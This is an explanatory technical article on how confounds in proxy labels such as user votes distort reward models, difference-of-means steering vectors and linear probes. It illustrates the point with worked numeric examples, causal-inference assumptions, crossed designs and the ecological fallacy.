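# Confounded proxy signals in preference learning and feature-direction extraction

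## Preference labels, reward models and directions in activations

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of large language models use it for qualities such as helpfulness, which a rater can often recognise but nobody can write down as a formula. A related line of research looks for such qualities inside an existing model. Researchers search the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a direction that represents, say, honesty or refusal. Both kinds of work start from labelled examples, and in both the label is usually a proxy for the quality that people care about.

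Suppose a team wants its chatbot to give helpful answers. The team can't record helpfulness directly, so it puts a thumbs-up button under every answer and trains on the votes. Helpfulness is the *intended property*, which the designer wants to reward or detect, and the vote is the *proxy label*, which the team records in its place. One user might press the button because the answer fixed a bug and another because the answer was kind, but the database stores both votes as 1.

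In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward at Meta from a heart-shaped "Love" reaction instead of a thumbs-up. OpenAI also used a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025. The Meta team call such signals "practical proxies" and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so the team raised the share of positives to 10% in a dataset of a million examples. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the response received a heart or 0 if it did not.

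### From votes to a reward model

A *reward model* takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x,y). Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's output layer with a linear layer that produces a single score. They then train the whole model so that its scores fit the preference labels.

Developers can fit a reward model directly to single votes. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, and developers treat σ(r(x,y)) as the probability of a thumbs-up. Training minimizes a loss that equals −log σ(r) when the user gave a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) when the user did not. This loss is called binary cross-entropy, and Han and colleagues used it to fit their model.

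Comparisons are the more common format. A rater sees one prompt with two responses, y and y′, and picks one. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) write each comparison as a tuple (x, y, y′, ℓ), where x is the prompt and ℓ is 1 if the rater chose y and 0 otherwise. Developers can also create pairs from ratings by collecting several scored responses to one prompt and pairing the best with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. In either case, the preferred response may not be good. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

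The standard account of how a rater chooses is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength and that choices are a noisy reflection of the strengths:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

If y scores 2 and y′ scores 1, the model predicts that raters choose y with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of every label unchanged. Preference data can therefore determine the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but cannot place answers to different prompts on a common scale.

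Write y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. The loss for a single comparison is

L = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. When the chosen response already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. When it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. The pull on the score difference is 1 − σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)), which comes to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs that the model orders wrongly move it most. The pull is the same whatever made the rater choose.

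### Training a model against the reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) puts the fitted reward to work. The model in training is the *policy*, written π(y|x): a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts probability towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the competent model it began as. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift from a frozen copy, the reference model π_ref, and maximise

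E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows fast when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

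This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. At β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.5 raises this to 88%, and at β = 0.1 it is above 99.99%, so a modest gap in reward becomes near-certainty. The function of the prompt that preference data leave undetermined does not affect the best policy, because it cancels against Z(x).

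Practical systems approximate this solution, often with several rewards at once. Han and colleagues drew four candidate responses at a time and updated the policy on the highest-scoring one (best-of-N sampling with N = 4), with a KL penalty. They weighted separate reward models for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and weighted the Love reward at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the run.

### Activations and the directions in them

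A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. The list at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, or *activation*. In their paper on EasySteer, a software framework for intervening on activations, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) write it as a vector h with d components, where d is the width of the model and is often in the thousands. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers take the activation at its last token or average the activations over the tokens of the answer.

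Much of the work on activations relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a high-level concept as a direction in activation space. If the hypothesis holds for honesty, then activations from honest and dishonest text differ by a shift along one vector, which researchers call a *feature direction*. The formulas for finding a feature direction return a vector whether or not the hypothesis is true of the concept.

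The labelled examples come from several sources. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes *contrastive pairs*, which are two copies of the same multiple-choice question, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other in the letter of the answer that does not. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 50 positive and 50 negative synthetic texts for each steering vector.

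For a worked example, shrink d to 2 and let each class have three activations.

| Class | Activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (2, 0), (4, 2), (6, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Negative | (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4) | (2, 2) |

The *difference-of-means direction* is the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one:

v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (4, 2) − (2, 2) = (2, 0)

To use v as a detector, a researcher projects each activation onto it, which here amounts to ranking the six points by their first coordinate. The positives have coordinates 2, 4 and 6 and the negatives 0, 2 and 4, so the classes overlap. The usual summary of such a ranking is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The positive scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs,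 ties in two and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold, but a good value does not show which threshold to use.

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on the same labels. It predicts

P(positive) = σ(w·h + b)

and training chooses the vector w and the constant b by minimising binary cross-entropy, the loss that Han and colleagues used for hearts. On the six points a good probe has w = (1, −1) and b = −1. Every positive then gets w·h + b = 1 and every negative gets −1, so the AUROC is 1. What the probe exploits is that each class is spread out along the diagonal: subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the spread and leaves the shift. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this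 same configuration, in which the classes overlap considerably along the difference-of-means line while a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

The two directions are more closely related than they appear from the numbers. If w starts at zero and the classes are the same size, the first step of gradient descent on the probe's loss points exactly along μ₊ − μ₋. Later steps can turn away from that direction, as Im and Li note, and here they turn towards (1, −1).

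A *steering vector* is a feature direction that researchers add to the activations while the model is generating text:

h → h + αv

They do this at a chosen layer, and every later layer computes from the altered state. The number α sets the strength. A positive α is meant to strengthen the concept and a negative one to suppress it. With α = 1 and v = (2, 0), each of the three negative activations moves exactly onto the positive activation beside it in the table, so (0, 0) moves to (2, 0). Steering with the probe's w = (1, −1) moves (0, 0) to (1, −1) instead. That point is on the positive side of the probe's boundary and has the same probe score as a real positive, but it is √2 away from (2, 0). On these points, w is therefore a better detector than v but a worse steering vector, if steering is judged by distance from the matching positive activation.

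Im and Li prove more generally that, among all fixed vectors, the mean difference gives the smallest average squared distance between steered negatives and their positive partners. The theorem is about distances between activations, so it does not establish that the generated text shows the behaviour or that the pairs differed only in that behaviour.

### What the labels leave out

A reward model and a feature direction involve nearly the same arithmetic. The final layer of a reward model is linear, so its score is w·h for the last activation h, and the difference in score between a preferred response and a rejected one is w·(h − h′). The Bradley-Terry loss is then −log σ(w·(h − h′)), which is the loss of a logistic probe whose input is the difference between the two activations.

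The six points can be treated as three preference pairs, with each positive chosen over the negative beside it. Every difference h − h′ equals (2, 0), and the loss for each pair is −log σ(2w₁), where w₁ is the weight on the first coordinate. The loss doesn't depend on the weight on the second coordinate, so if that weight starts at zero it stays there, and the fitted reward's weight vector points along the difference of means. Real training also adjusts the layers underneath, which changes the activations but not the form of the loss.

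In all of these procedures, someone supplies labeled examples, and the procedure returns a function that tends to be high on one class and low on the other. The intended property is not among the inputs. If the Meta team had renamed their column of hearts "accuracy", the gradients and final weights would have been the same. A feature that merely accompanies the label in the data, which is roughly what a confound is, can therefore separate the classes just as well as the property the designers had in mind.

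Averaging over more examples doesn't remove a confound. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual argument for the difference of means, which is that variation unrelated to the behaviour averages out over many samples, leaving the direction that distinguishes the two populations. This holds only for variation that is also unrelated to the label. If the positive texts are on average longer than the negative ones, length remains in the difference of means however many texts the researcher adds. The argument depends on the two populations being matched apart from the target behaviour.

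People use feature directions and reward models differently after fitting them. They mostly use a feature direction as a detector on activations that the model produces anyway, or add it at a strength they choose. A reward model is trained to order the responses in a fixed dataset, but an optimiser then searches for whatever scores highest, including responses unlike any that a rater saw. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this mismatch between how developers fit a reward and how they use it as a possible source of poor policies. The distinction is not strict, since *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* makes a steering vector part of the training signal, and a direction used that way is under the same optimisation pressure as a reward.

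## What a confound is and when data can expose it

A *confound* is a feature that varies with the proxy label in the data and that a model can learn instead of the intended property. Suppose kind answers get more thumbs-up votes than curt ones. If the designers wanted helpfulness, kindness is a confound. If another team used the same votes to train a chatbot for kindness, helpfulness would be the confound. Which feature is the confound depends on what the designers intended, so no statistic computed from the votes can identify it.

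Neuroscientists have the same problem when they predict illness from brain scans. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) points out that patients tend to move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, so a model that seems to detect a disease may mostly reflect head motion. Age is a less obvious case. It matters for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, but a doctor already knows the patient's age, so it is a confound when the goal is to measure what the scan adds.

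The words "can learn" exclude some features. Votes may be higher on weekends, but a reward model that receives only the prompt and the response can't use the day of the week unless the text reveals it.

A feature can correlate with the label because raters respond to it, as when they reward flattery, or because it correlates with something else they respond to. For example, if correct programming answers usually contain a code block, answers with code blocks will tend to get higher votes even from raters who care only about correctness. Adding a code block to a wrong answer would not change its votes from these raters, but adding flattery would raise votes from raters who reward it. A model trained on the votes can learn to favor either feature.

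### Noise, common causes and mediators

Some votes are mistakes. Suppose users hit the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the answer, and that without mistakes the two classes would be the same size. Every difference between the classes then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so a feature that was 40 percentage points more common among the positives is now 32 points more common. The difference of means therefore gets shorter but keeps its direction. In a comparison between two answers, the mistakes turn a 75% preference into a 70% one, and the better-liked answer stays ahead. Collecting more votes is a good response to this kind of noise, but not if the mistakes depend on the answer, for instance because readers tire and misjudge long answers more often than short ones.

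In causal inference, the narrower term "confounder" means a variable that distorts the estimated effect of an exposure (such as a drug) on an outcome. Statisticians used to define it as a variable that precedes the exposure and is associated with both. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) reject this definition because controlling for some variables that fit it introduces bias where there was none. They compare six candidate definitions and find only one under which controlling for all confounders removes the confounding and each confounder helps to remove or reduce bias in some context. Under that definition, a variable C that precedes the exposure is a confounder if there is a set X of other pre-exposure variables such that controlling for C and X together removes the confounding, but controlling for any smaller subset of these variables does not.

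In preference data, the simple case is a *common cause*, a variable that influences both what a rater sees and how the rater votes. A rater's profession can be a common cause, but the length of a response can't, because it is part of what the rater sees. Assigning texts to raters at random removes every common cause of this kind. It doesn't change the texts themselves, so if correct answers were longer than wrong ones, they still are, and length remains a confound in the broad sense.

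A *mediator* comes after the cause and transmits its effect. *Data Science in an Agent-Based Simulation World* (2023) distinguishes mediators from confounders using the example of exercise and lung cancer. Smoking is a confounder because it affects both. Exercise influences immune function, which in turn influences the disease, so immune function is a mediator. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) also treats a mediator as a post-treatment variable by definition.

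Suppose worked examples are one of the things that make a chatbot's answers helpful. 80% of helpful answers contain one, compared with 20% of unhelpful answers, and users vote up 90% of answers with a worked example and 30% of those without. Helpful answers then get a thumbs-up 78% of the time and unhelpful ones 42%. An analyst who treats worked examples as a confound and controls for them will find that this 36-point gap vanishes, and may conclude that users don't care about helpfulness. A designer who acts on that conclusion by removing the credit for worked examples would be removing much of what made the answers good.

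The correlations alone don't distinguish this situation from one in which worked examples merely accompany good answers. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of how the feature works, or an experiment. A mediator can also stop transmitting quality, since a chatbot can learn to append worked examples that illustrate nothing. The same issues arise with response length, as the evidence on reward models will show. Usage of the term "confound" also varies. Chyzhyk and colleagues, for example, allow that a confound may either mediate an association or be a hidden common cause of it.

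### What votes can identify

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar bring the machinery of causal inference to reward modelling. They treat a prompt and its two answers as a treatment given to a rater, and the vote as the outcome. Each rater has a *potential outcome* L(x; y, y′) for every possible comparison, meaning the vote that this person would cast on prompt x with answers y and y′. The data contain one of these votes, or a few, and the reward model has to predict the rest. Three assumptions make that possible in principle:

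- *Consistency*: the recorded vote is the rater's potential outcome for the comparison that the rater actually saw, L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- *Unconfoundedness*: the potential outcomes are independent of which comparison a rater saw, L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′).
- *Positivity*: every comparison has some chance of appearing, 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

Consistency ties a recorded vote to a fact about one person's preferences. It would fail if votes also depended on what the rater had read earlier in the session. Unconfoundedness allows the people who saw a comparison to stand in for the people who didn't, and positivity guarantees that somebody saw it. From the three together the paper derives

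E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The left side is the share of all raters who would prefer y, and the right side is the share who did prefer it among those who saw the pair. Only the right side is observable.

However, the equation models votes, not the property they are meant to indicate. If raters reward flattery, then flattery is a genuine cause of L, and a reward model that satisfies every assumption will correctly predict that flattering answers win. The framework protects against features that merely accompany correctness, such as code blocks, but not against raters whose preferences differ from the designer's.

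Unconfoundedness concerns who scores a text, not what the text contains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think ordinary data collection easily violates it because users write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, so they get answers full of jargon, which they are also more likely to prefer. In an illustration with invented numbers, experts are 20% of users but 80% of those who see a jargon-filled answer beside a plain one. Experts choose the jargon 80% of the time and everybody else chooses it 30% of the time. Jargon then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the comparisons in the data, but would win only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% among all users. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the data gets the sign wrong, giving jargon a lead of 0.85 when the figure for all users is −0.41.

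If the team recorded who was an expert, it could correct the estimate by computing the two rates separately, 80% and 30%, and weighting them by each group's share of all users. This works only if both assumptions hold within each group. In particular, some non-experts must have seen comparisons of this sort. Assigning prompts at random would also remove the bias, but the two groups would still disagree, and how to fit a single reward to pooled raters is a separate problem.

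Positivity as stated cannot realistically hold for text, because almost no possible answer appears in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features instead of whole texts. They assume *latent sufficiency*, which means that a text affects the reward only through some set of features, such as the prompt's topic and the response's correctness or style. *Latent positivity* then requires only that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing. Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, these two assumptions let a team use votes on rated texts to predict the vote on an unrated text with the same features.

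However, the features must be the right ones. If the set omits something that influences the votes, the estimates will have omitted-variable bias, and if it includes something merely correlated with the true causes, the reward can come to depend on it. In practice, the model must also learn the features from the data. Some combinations of features are also naturally rare. For example, a complete answer usually takes some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and succinct. The paper notes that the assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments may allow identification under weaker conditions.

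### Two experiments with thin overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as combinations grow rare, using UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness (z₁) and instruction-following (z₂). They set the true reward to ¼z₁ + ¾z₂ and used it to determine every label, but did not give the model the two scores. Four training sets of 15,000 comparisons differed only in ρ, the correlation between a pair's truthfulness gap and its instruction-following gap. The reward model was a small neural network on top of fixed Llama-3-8B embeddings. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other contained only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

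| Training correlation ρ | Accuracy, same correlation (%) | Accuracy, features opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

A developer who checked only held-out data of the same kind would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom, but on the opposed pairs it falls by 6.7 points. The opposed pairs are probably harder for any model, because the true rewards tend to be closer together when the two features pull in opposite directions. This would explain the gap of almost 5 points in the top row, so the fall down the right-hand column is the better measure of the damage from correlation.

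Only pairs in which the features disagree carry much information about how to weigh them. For normally distributed gaps, the paper gives the fraction of such pairs as ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at ρ = 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get without any tampering. Truthfulness is a relevant feature in this experiment, with a quarter of the weight, so the error being shown is getting the weights wrong. The conditions are unusually clean because the labels follow a known formula.

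Their second experiment concerns a common cause. HH-RLHF is a public preference dataset with a "helpful" subset, rated for helpfulness, and a "harmless" subset, rated for harmlessness. The two subsets also contain different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels that score each subset by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary the share of training examples in which the rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from 0.5 (no relation) to 1.0 (the original data). They trained each model on 30,000 examples and gave it the rater's objective.

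They compared three designs. The Base model takes the objective as an extra input. The Multihead model computes one shared representation of the text and passes it to a separate output for each objective. The Adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. The table gives accuracy on mismatched test examples, such as a prompt from the harmless subset judged for helpfulness.

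| Share of matching examples in training | Base (%) | Multihead (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The adversarial method helps only when training includes some mismatched examples, and at 0.8 it leads the Base model by 4.6 points. When training includes none, its advantage disappears and all three designs score below 55% on mismatched examples, though they score between 64% and 68% on matched ones. The experiment also supplied a record of each user's objective, which a deployed chatbot doesn't have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring objectives from past interactions.

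### How a confound enters a direction

For feature directions, the error has a short formula. Let t be 1 if a text has the intended property and 0 if not, let c do the same for the confound, and suppose that activations follow

h = a·t + b·c + noise

where a and b are the vectors along which the model represents the two features. The mean activation of the positive class is a times the frequency of t among the positives, plus b times the frequency of c among them, plus the average noise. The same holds for the negatives. Subtract one from the other, and if the noise has the same average in both classes it cancels:

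v = a·Δt + b·Δc

Here Δt and Δc are the differences between the positive and negative classes in how often the property and the confound occur. Suppose the property occurs in 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, and the confound occurs in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Then Δt = 0.4, Δc = 0.8 and v = 0.4a + 0.8b. If a and b have length 1 and are perpendicular, v has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the property's direction, which the researcher wanted, and 0.89 with the confound's.

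As a detector, this v gives a text with only the confound a score of 0.8 and a text with only the property a score of 0.4, so it ranks the wrong text higher. As a steering vector, it must be multiplied by 2.5 to add one full unit of a, which also adds two units of b. A larger sample does not remove the second term, and choosing different data removes it only if Δc becomes zero.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state the matching positive result in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In a model of the same form, the difference of means recovers a concept's own direction if the concept varies independently of the other concept and of the noise. This condition applies to the examples used to estimate the direction, so a researcher can meet it with a balanced contrastive set even if the two concepts always occurred together in the data used to train the model.

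*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows this contamination in a small experiment. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, it compares vectors built from two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. For a mean-difference method that centres activations on their overall mean, the skewed data cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the dominant topic. Removing the component along that direction, using the true topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. Topic therefore accounted for roughly the whole loss, at least for these ten concepts and a confound that was already labelled.

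### Regressions and probes

If a researcher has measured both t and c on every text, regressing the activations on the two features together gives separate least-squares estimates of a and b. Correlation between the features makes these estimates less precise, but they remain centred on the right values as long as some texts have one feature without the other.

This relies on accurate measurements, and properties such as helpfulness are hard to measure. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy proxy for temperature, leaves a correlation of 0.33,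 and a spurious effect of ice cream remained in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Similarly, if t is a noisy rating of helpfulness and c is an exact word count, the regression will attribute some of helpfulness's effect to length.

A bigger sample makes the false effect easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni find that the rate of false positives rises with sample size, other things equal. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also finds, in simulations with neural networks, that controlling for a noisy variable removes only part of the bias and that more data doesn't reduce the rest.

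A linear probe, by contrast, predicts the label from the activations, and nothing in its loss discourages it from using c. With the frequencies above, c alone predicts the proxy label correctly 90% of the time and t alone only 70%, so a probe that relies on c predicts the label well. Even with a perfect label for t, the probe may still rely on c, because the representation of t in the activations may be noisy.

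Suppose one coordinate of the activation, u, matches t in 80% of texts, while another records c exactly, and c matches t in 90% of the training texts. If the two kinds of mismatch are independent and the classes are equal in size, the best probe computes the log-odds of t by adding or subtracting log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for u and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for c. When u is 1 and c is 0, the total is −0.81, which gives t a probability of 31%. Because c has the larger weight, the probe's yes-or-no answer always matches c. Its accuracy is 90% in training but drops to 50% on texts where c is unrelated to t. Thresholding u alone would give 80% on both. If u matched t perfectly, the best probe would ignore c.

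*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates an extreme case, in which the representation did not contain the concept at all. A probe for the concept scored about 50%, which is chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task. Once the two were correlated, the probe beat chance by using the main-task feature. When the representation did contain the concept, probes still used the main-task feature more as the correlation grew. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that spurious correlations are a considerable risk because high-dimensional activations have so many directions in which one could appear. It mentions counterfactual data, in which researchers change the concept itself and observe the effect, as one way to make probes more causally relevant.

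### Crossed designs and aliasing

A *crossed design* is a dataset in which the intended property and a suspected confound vary independently, so that all combinations occur. Suppose a team wants to know what an existing reward model responds to. The team writes texts that are helpful or not (t) and flattering or not (c), in all four combinations, and records the model's mean score for each combination.

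| | Flattering | Not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Not helpful** | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Helpfulness raises the score by 0.3, whether the text is flattering (0.9 − 0.6) or not (0.4 − 0.1). Flattery raises it by 0.5, whether the text is helpful (0.9 − 0.4) or not (0.6 − 0.1). These differences are the model's *reliance* on each feature, the change in score when that feature changes and the other measured features stay fixed. This reward model relies more on flattery than on helpfulness, so it scores a useless compliment (0.6) higher than a blunt but useful answer (0.4).

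Now suppose the team had collected only texts that were both helpful and flattering and texts that were neither. The two groups' mean scores are 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. If individual scores stay close to these means, the reward model separates helpful from unhelpful texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But a reward model that ignored flattery, or one that ignored helpfulness, could have produced the same two means.

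| Scoring rule | Both | Neither | Helpful only | Flattering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.8t | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 + 0.8c | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 + 0.3t + 0.5c | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This is *aliasing*, which means that two features coincide on every example, so the data cannot separate them. It affects training as well as testing. All three rules fit the two-cell data equally well, and Fel and colleagues note that, in general, two features that reduce the loss equally are equally good choices for training. The choice then depends on something other than the data, such as the starting weights or a preference for small ones. For instance, a light penalty on squared weights would divide the 0.8 equally and give each feature about 0.4, but the data support this split no better than any other.

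More data of the same kind can't help, because every new text has both features or neither. The three rules give it the same score, so it can't help us choose between them. A million such texts would determine the sum of the two effects very precisely, but not how much each feature contributes. The formula for directions has the same problem. With perfect aliasing, Δt equals Δc, so the difference of means is a multiple of a + b, and the regression meant to separate a from b has no unique solution.

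Near-aliasing is a milder condition. Suppose 980 of 1,000 texts are divided equally between the "both" and "neither" cells, 10 fall in each of the other two, and individual scores vary around their cell means with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the effects are additive, the standard error on the effect of helpfulness is 0.045, compared with 0.013 for 250 texts in every cell. Matching that precision would take about thirteen times as many texts from the lopsided source, and writing a few hundred texts for the two sparse cells would be far less work. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise describe the falling accuracy on UltraFeedback as a statistical difficulty that unlimited data would fix, since every combination still had some chance of appearing. HH-RLHF in its original form, where each prompt type came with one objective, is much closer to true aliasing. Researchers have also found aliased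 datasets when training probes for truth.

Filling the missing cells requires creating new examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ in a single feature. With existing data, a team can sometimes select a subset in which the property and the confound are independent, as Chyzhyk and colleagues do to build test sets for brain-scan models. They warn that when the property and the confound are too strongly related, the procedure has so little to choose from that it may return the same subset every time.

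Even a perfect cross of helpfulness and flattery leaves other features uncontrolled. If the helpful texts also happen to be more formal, formality coincides with helpfulness in all four cells, and the 0.3 credited to helpfulness may be partly due to formality.

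## Ratings that belong to groups

To separate helpfulness from length, a team needs ratings that differ between individual answers, but many ratings apply to a whole group of answers. For example, a leaderboard gives each chatbot one score, and a team short of labels might assign that score to everything the chatbot has written, which hides how its answers differ from each other. A rating can also combine the judgments of a group of raters. If a team records that 70% of users liked an answer but not which users they were, the rating hides how the raters differ.

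### Scores that items inherit

Let x be a feature of a text, such as its length, let y be its score, and let G be the group it comes from. The covariance of x and y splits into two parts:

Cov(x, y) = E[Cov(x, y | G)] + Cov(E[x | G], E[y | G])

The first part is the average covariance inside the groups, and the second is the covariance between the groups' averages. If every text has its group's score, y is constant inside each group, so the first part is zero for any feature x. Any covariance between x and y then comes only from differences between the groups' averages.

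Suppose three models have scores of 4, 6 and 8, and each has written three answers. The last column gives each answer's quality, which the team does not know.

| Model | Score | Lengths (words) | Quality of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50, 100, 150 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 6 | 150, 200, 250 | 7, 6, 5 |
| C | 8 | 250, 300, 350 | 9, 8, 7 |

The models' average lengths are 100, 200 and 300 words, and the better models write more. Within each model, however, the shorter answers are better. The covariance of length and quality is −33 within models and +133 between them. When the team replaces quality with the inherited score, the within-model covariance becomes 0 and the between-model covariance stays at +133. Regressing the inherited scores on length therefore gives a gain of 1.6 points per extra 100 words, although within each model quality falls by 2 points per extra 100 words.

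A reward model can learn length instead of quality even if the labels are good. Suppose a team makes 27 preference pairs by matching answers from different models and marking the higher-scoring model's answer as the winner. The marked winner is the better answer in 25 pairs and equally good in the other two. It is also the longer answer in 25 pairs and equally long in two, so a reward model that prefers longer answers fits these data very well. But the same reward model ranks the answers wrongly in all nine pairs where both come from the same model. Reinforcement learning depends on this kind of comparison because the candidate responses all come from one policy.

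More answers from the same models would not help. In a linear function w·h + b, b accounts for the overall level of the scores, so G groups give at most G − 1 independent contrasts, or two for three models. With activations of 4,096 dimensions, the function has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only three average scores to match. Unless the three groups' average activations lie on one line, some w matches those scores exactly, and another w would match scores of 8, 4 and 6 just as well.

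A single feature can also match the scores by chance when there are few groups. A feature without ties can rank three models in six orders. If all six are equally likely, a third of irrelevant features will rank the models in the same order as the scores or in the exact reverse. With ten models, the chance for any one feature falls to about 1 in 1.8 million, but a probe can combine thousands of features.

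### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the *ecological fallacy*. The standard demonstration is sociologist William S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.946 across nine large regions and 0.77 across states. Among individuals, the correlation between race and illiteracy was only 0.20. For immigrants, the correlation even changed sign, because states with more immigrants had less illiteracy although immigrants were more often illiterate than other people. This can happen if immigrants settle mainly where literacy is already high.

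Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give a political example. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did best in the North Carolina counties with the largest Black populations. His support came from white voters and was higher where more of their neighbours were Black. In a survey of the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for him. Someone who saw only the county totals might wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured him.

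Kuriwaki and McCartan also state a condition under which group data support conclusions about individuals. The average outcome among people of one category must not depend on how common that category is in their area, or on the size of the area. A weaker version requires this only among areas that are alike on measured covariates. For answers, the condition would mean that 150-word answers are equally good whether they come from a model that often writes at that length or one that seldom does. The table above violates this, since the 150-word answer from A has a quality of 3 and the one from B has 7. Adjusting for measured covariates may not fix the problem. On voting data where Kuriwaki and McCartan knew the truth, every method they tested tended to overestimate how far racial groups differed.

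In *Simpson's paradox*, a comparison that holds within each subgroup reverses when the data are pooled. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) illustrates it with two invented hospitals. Hospital A loses 60% of patients who arrive in poor health and 20% of those who arrive healthy. Hospital B does worse with both groups, losing 70% and 30%. Yet A's overall death rate is higher, at 50% compared with 40%, because three quarters of its patients arrive in poor health and a quarter of B's do.

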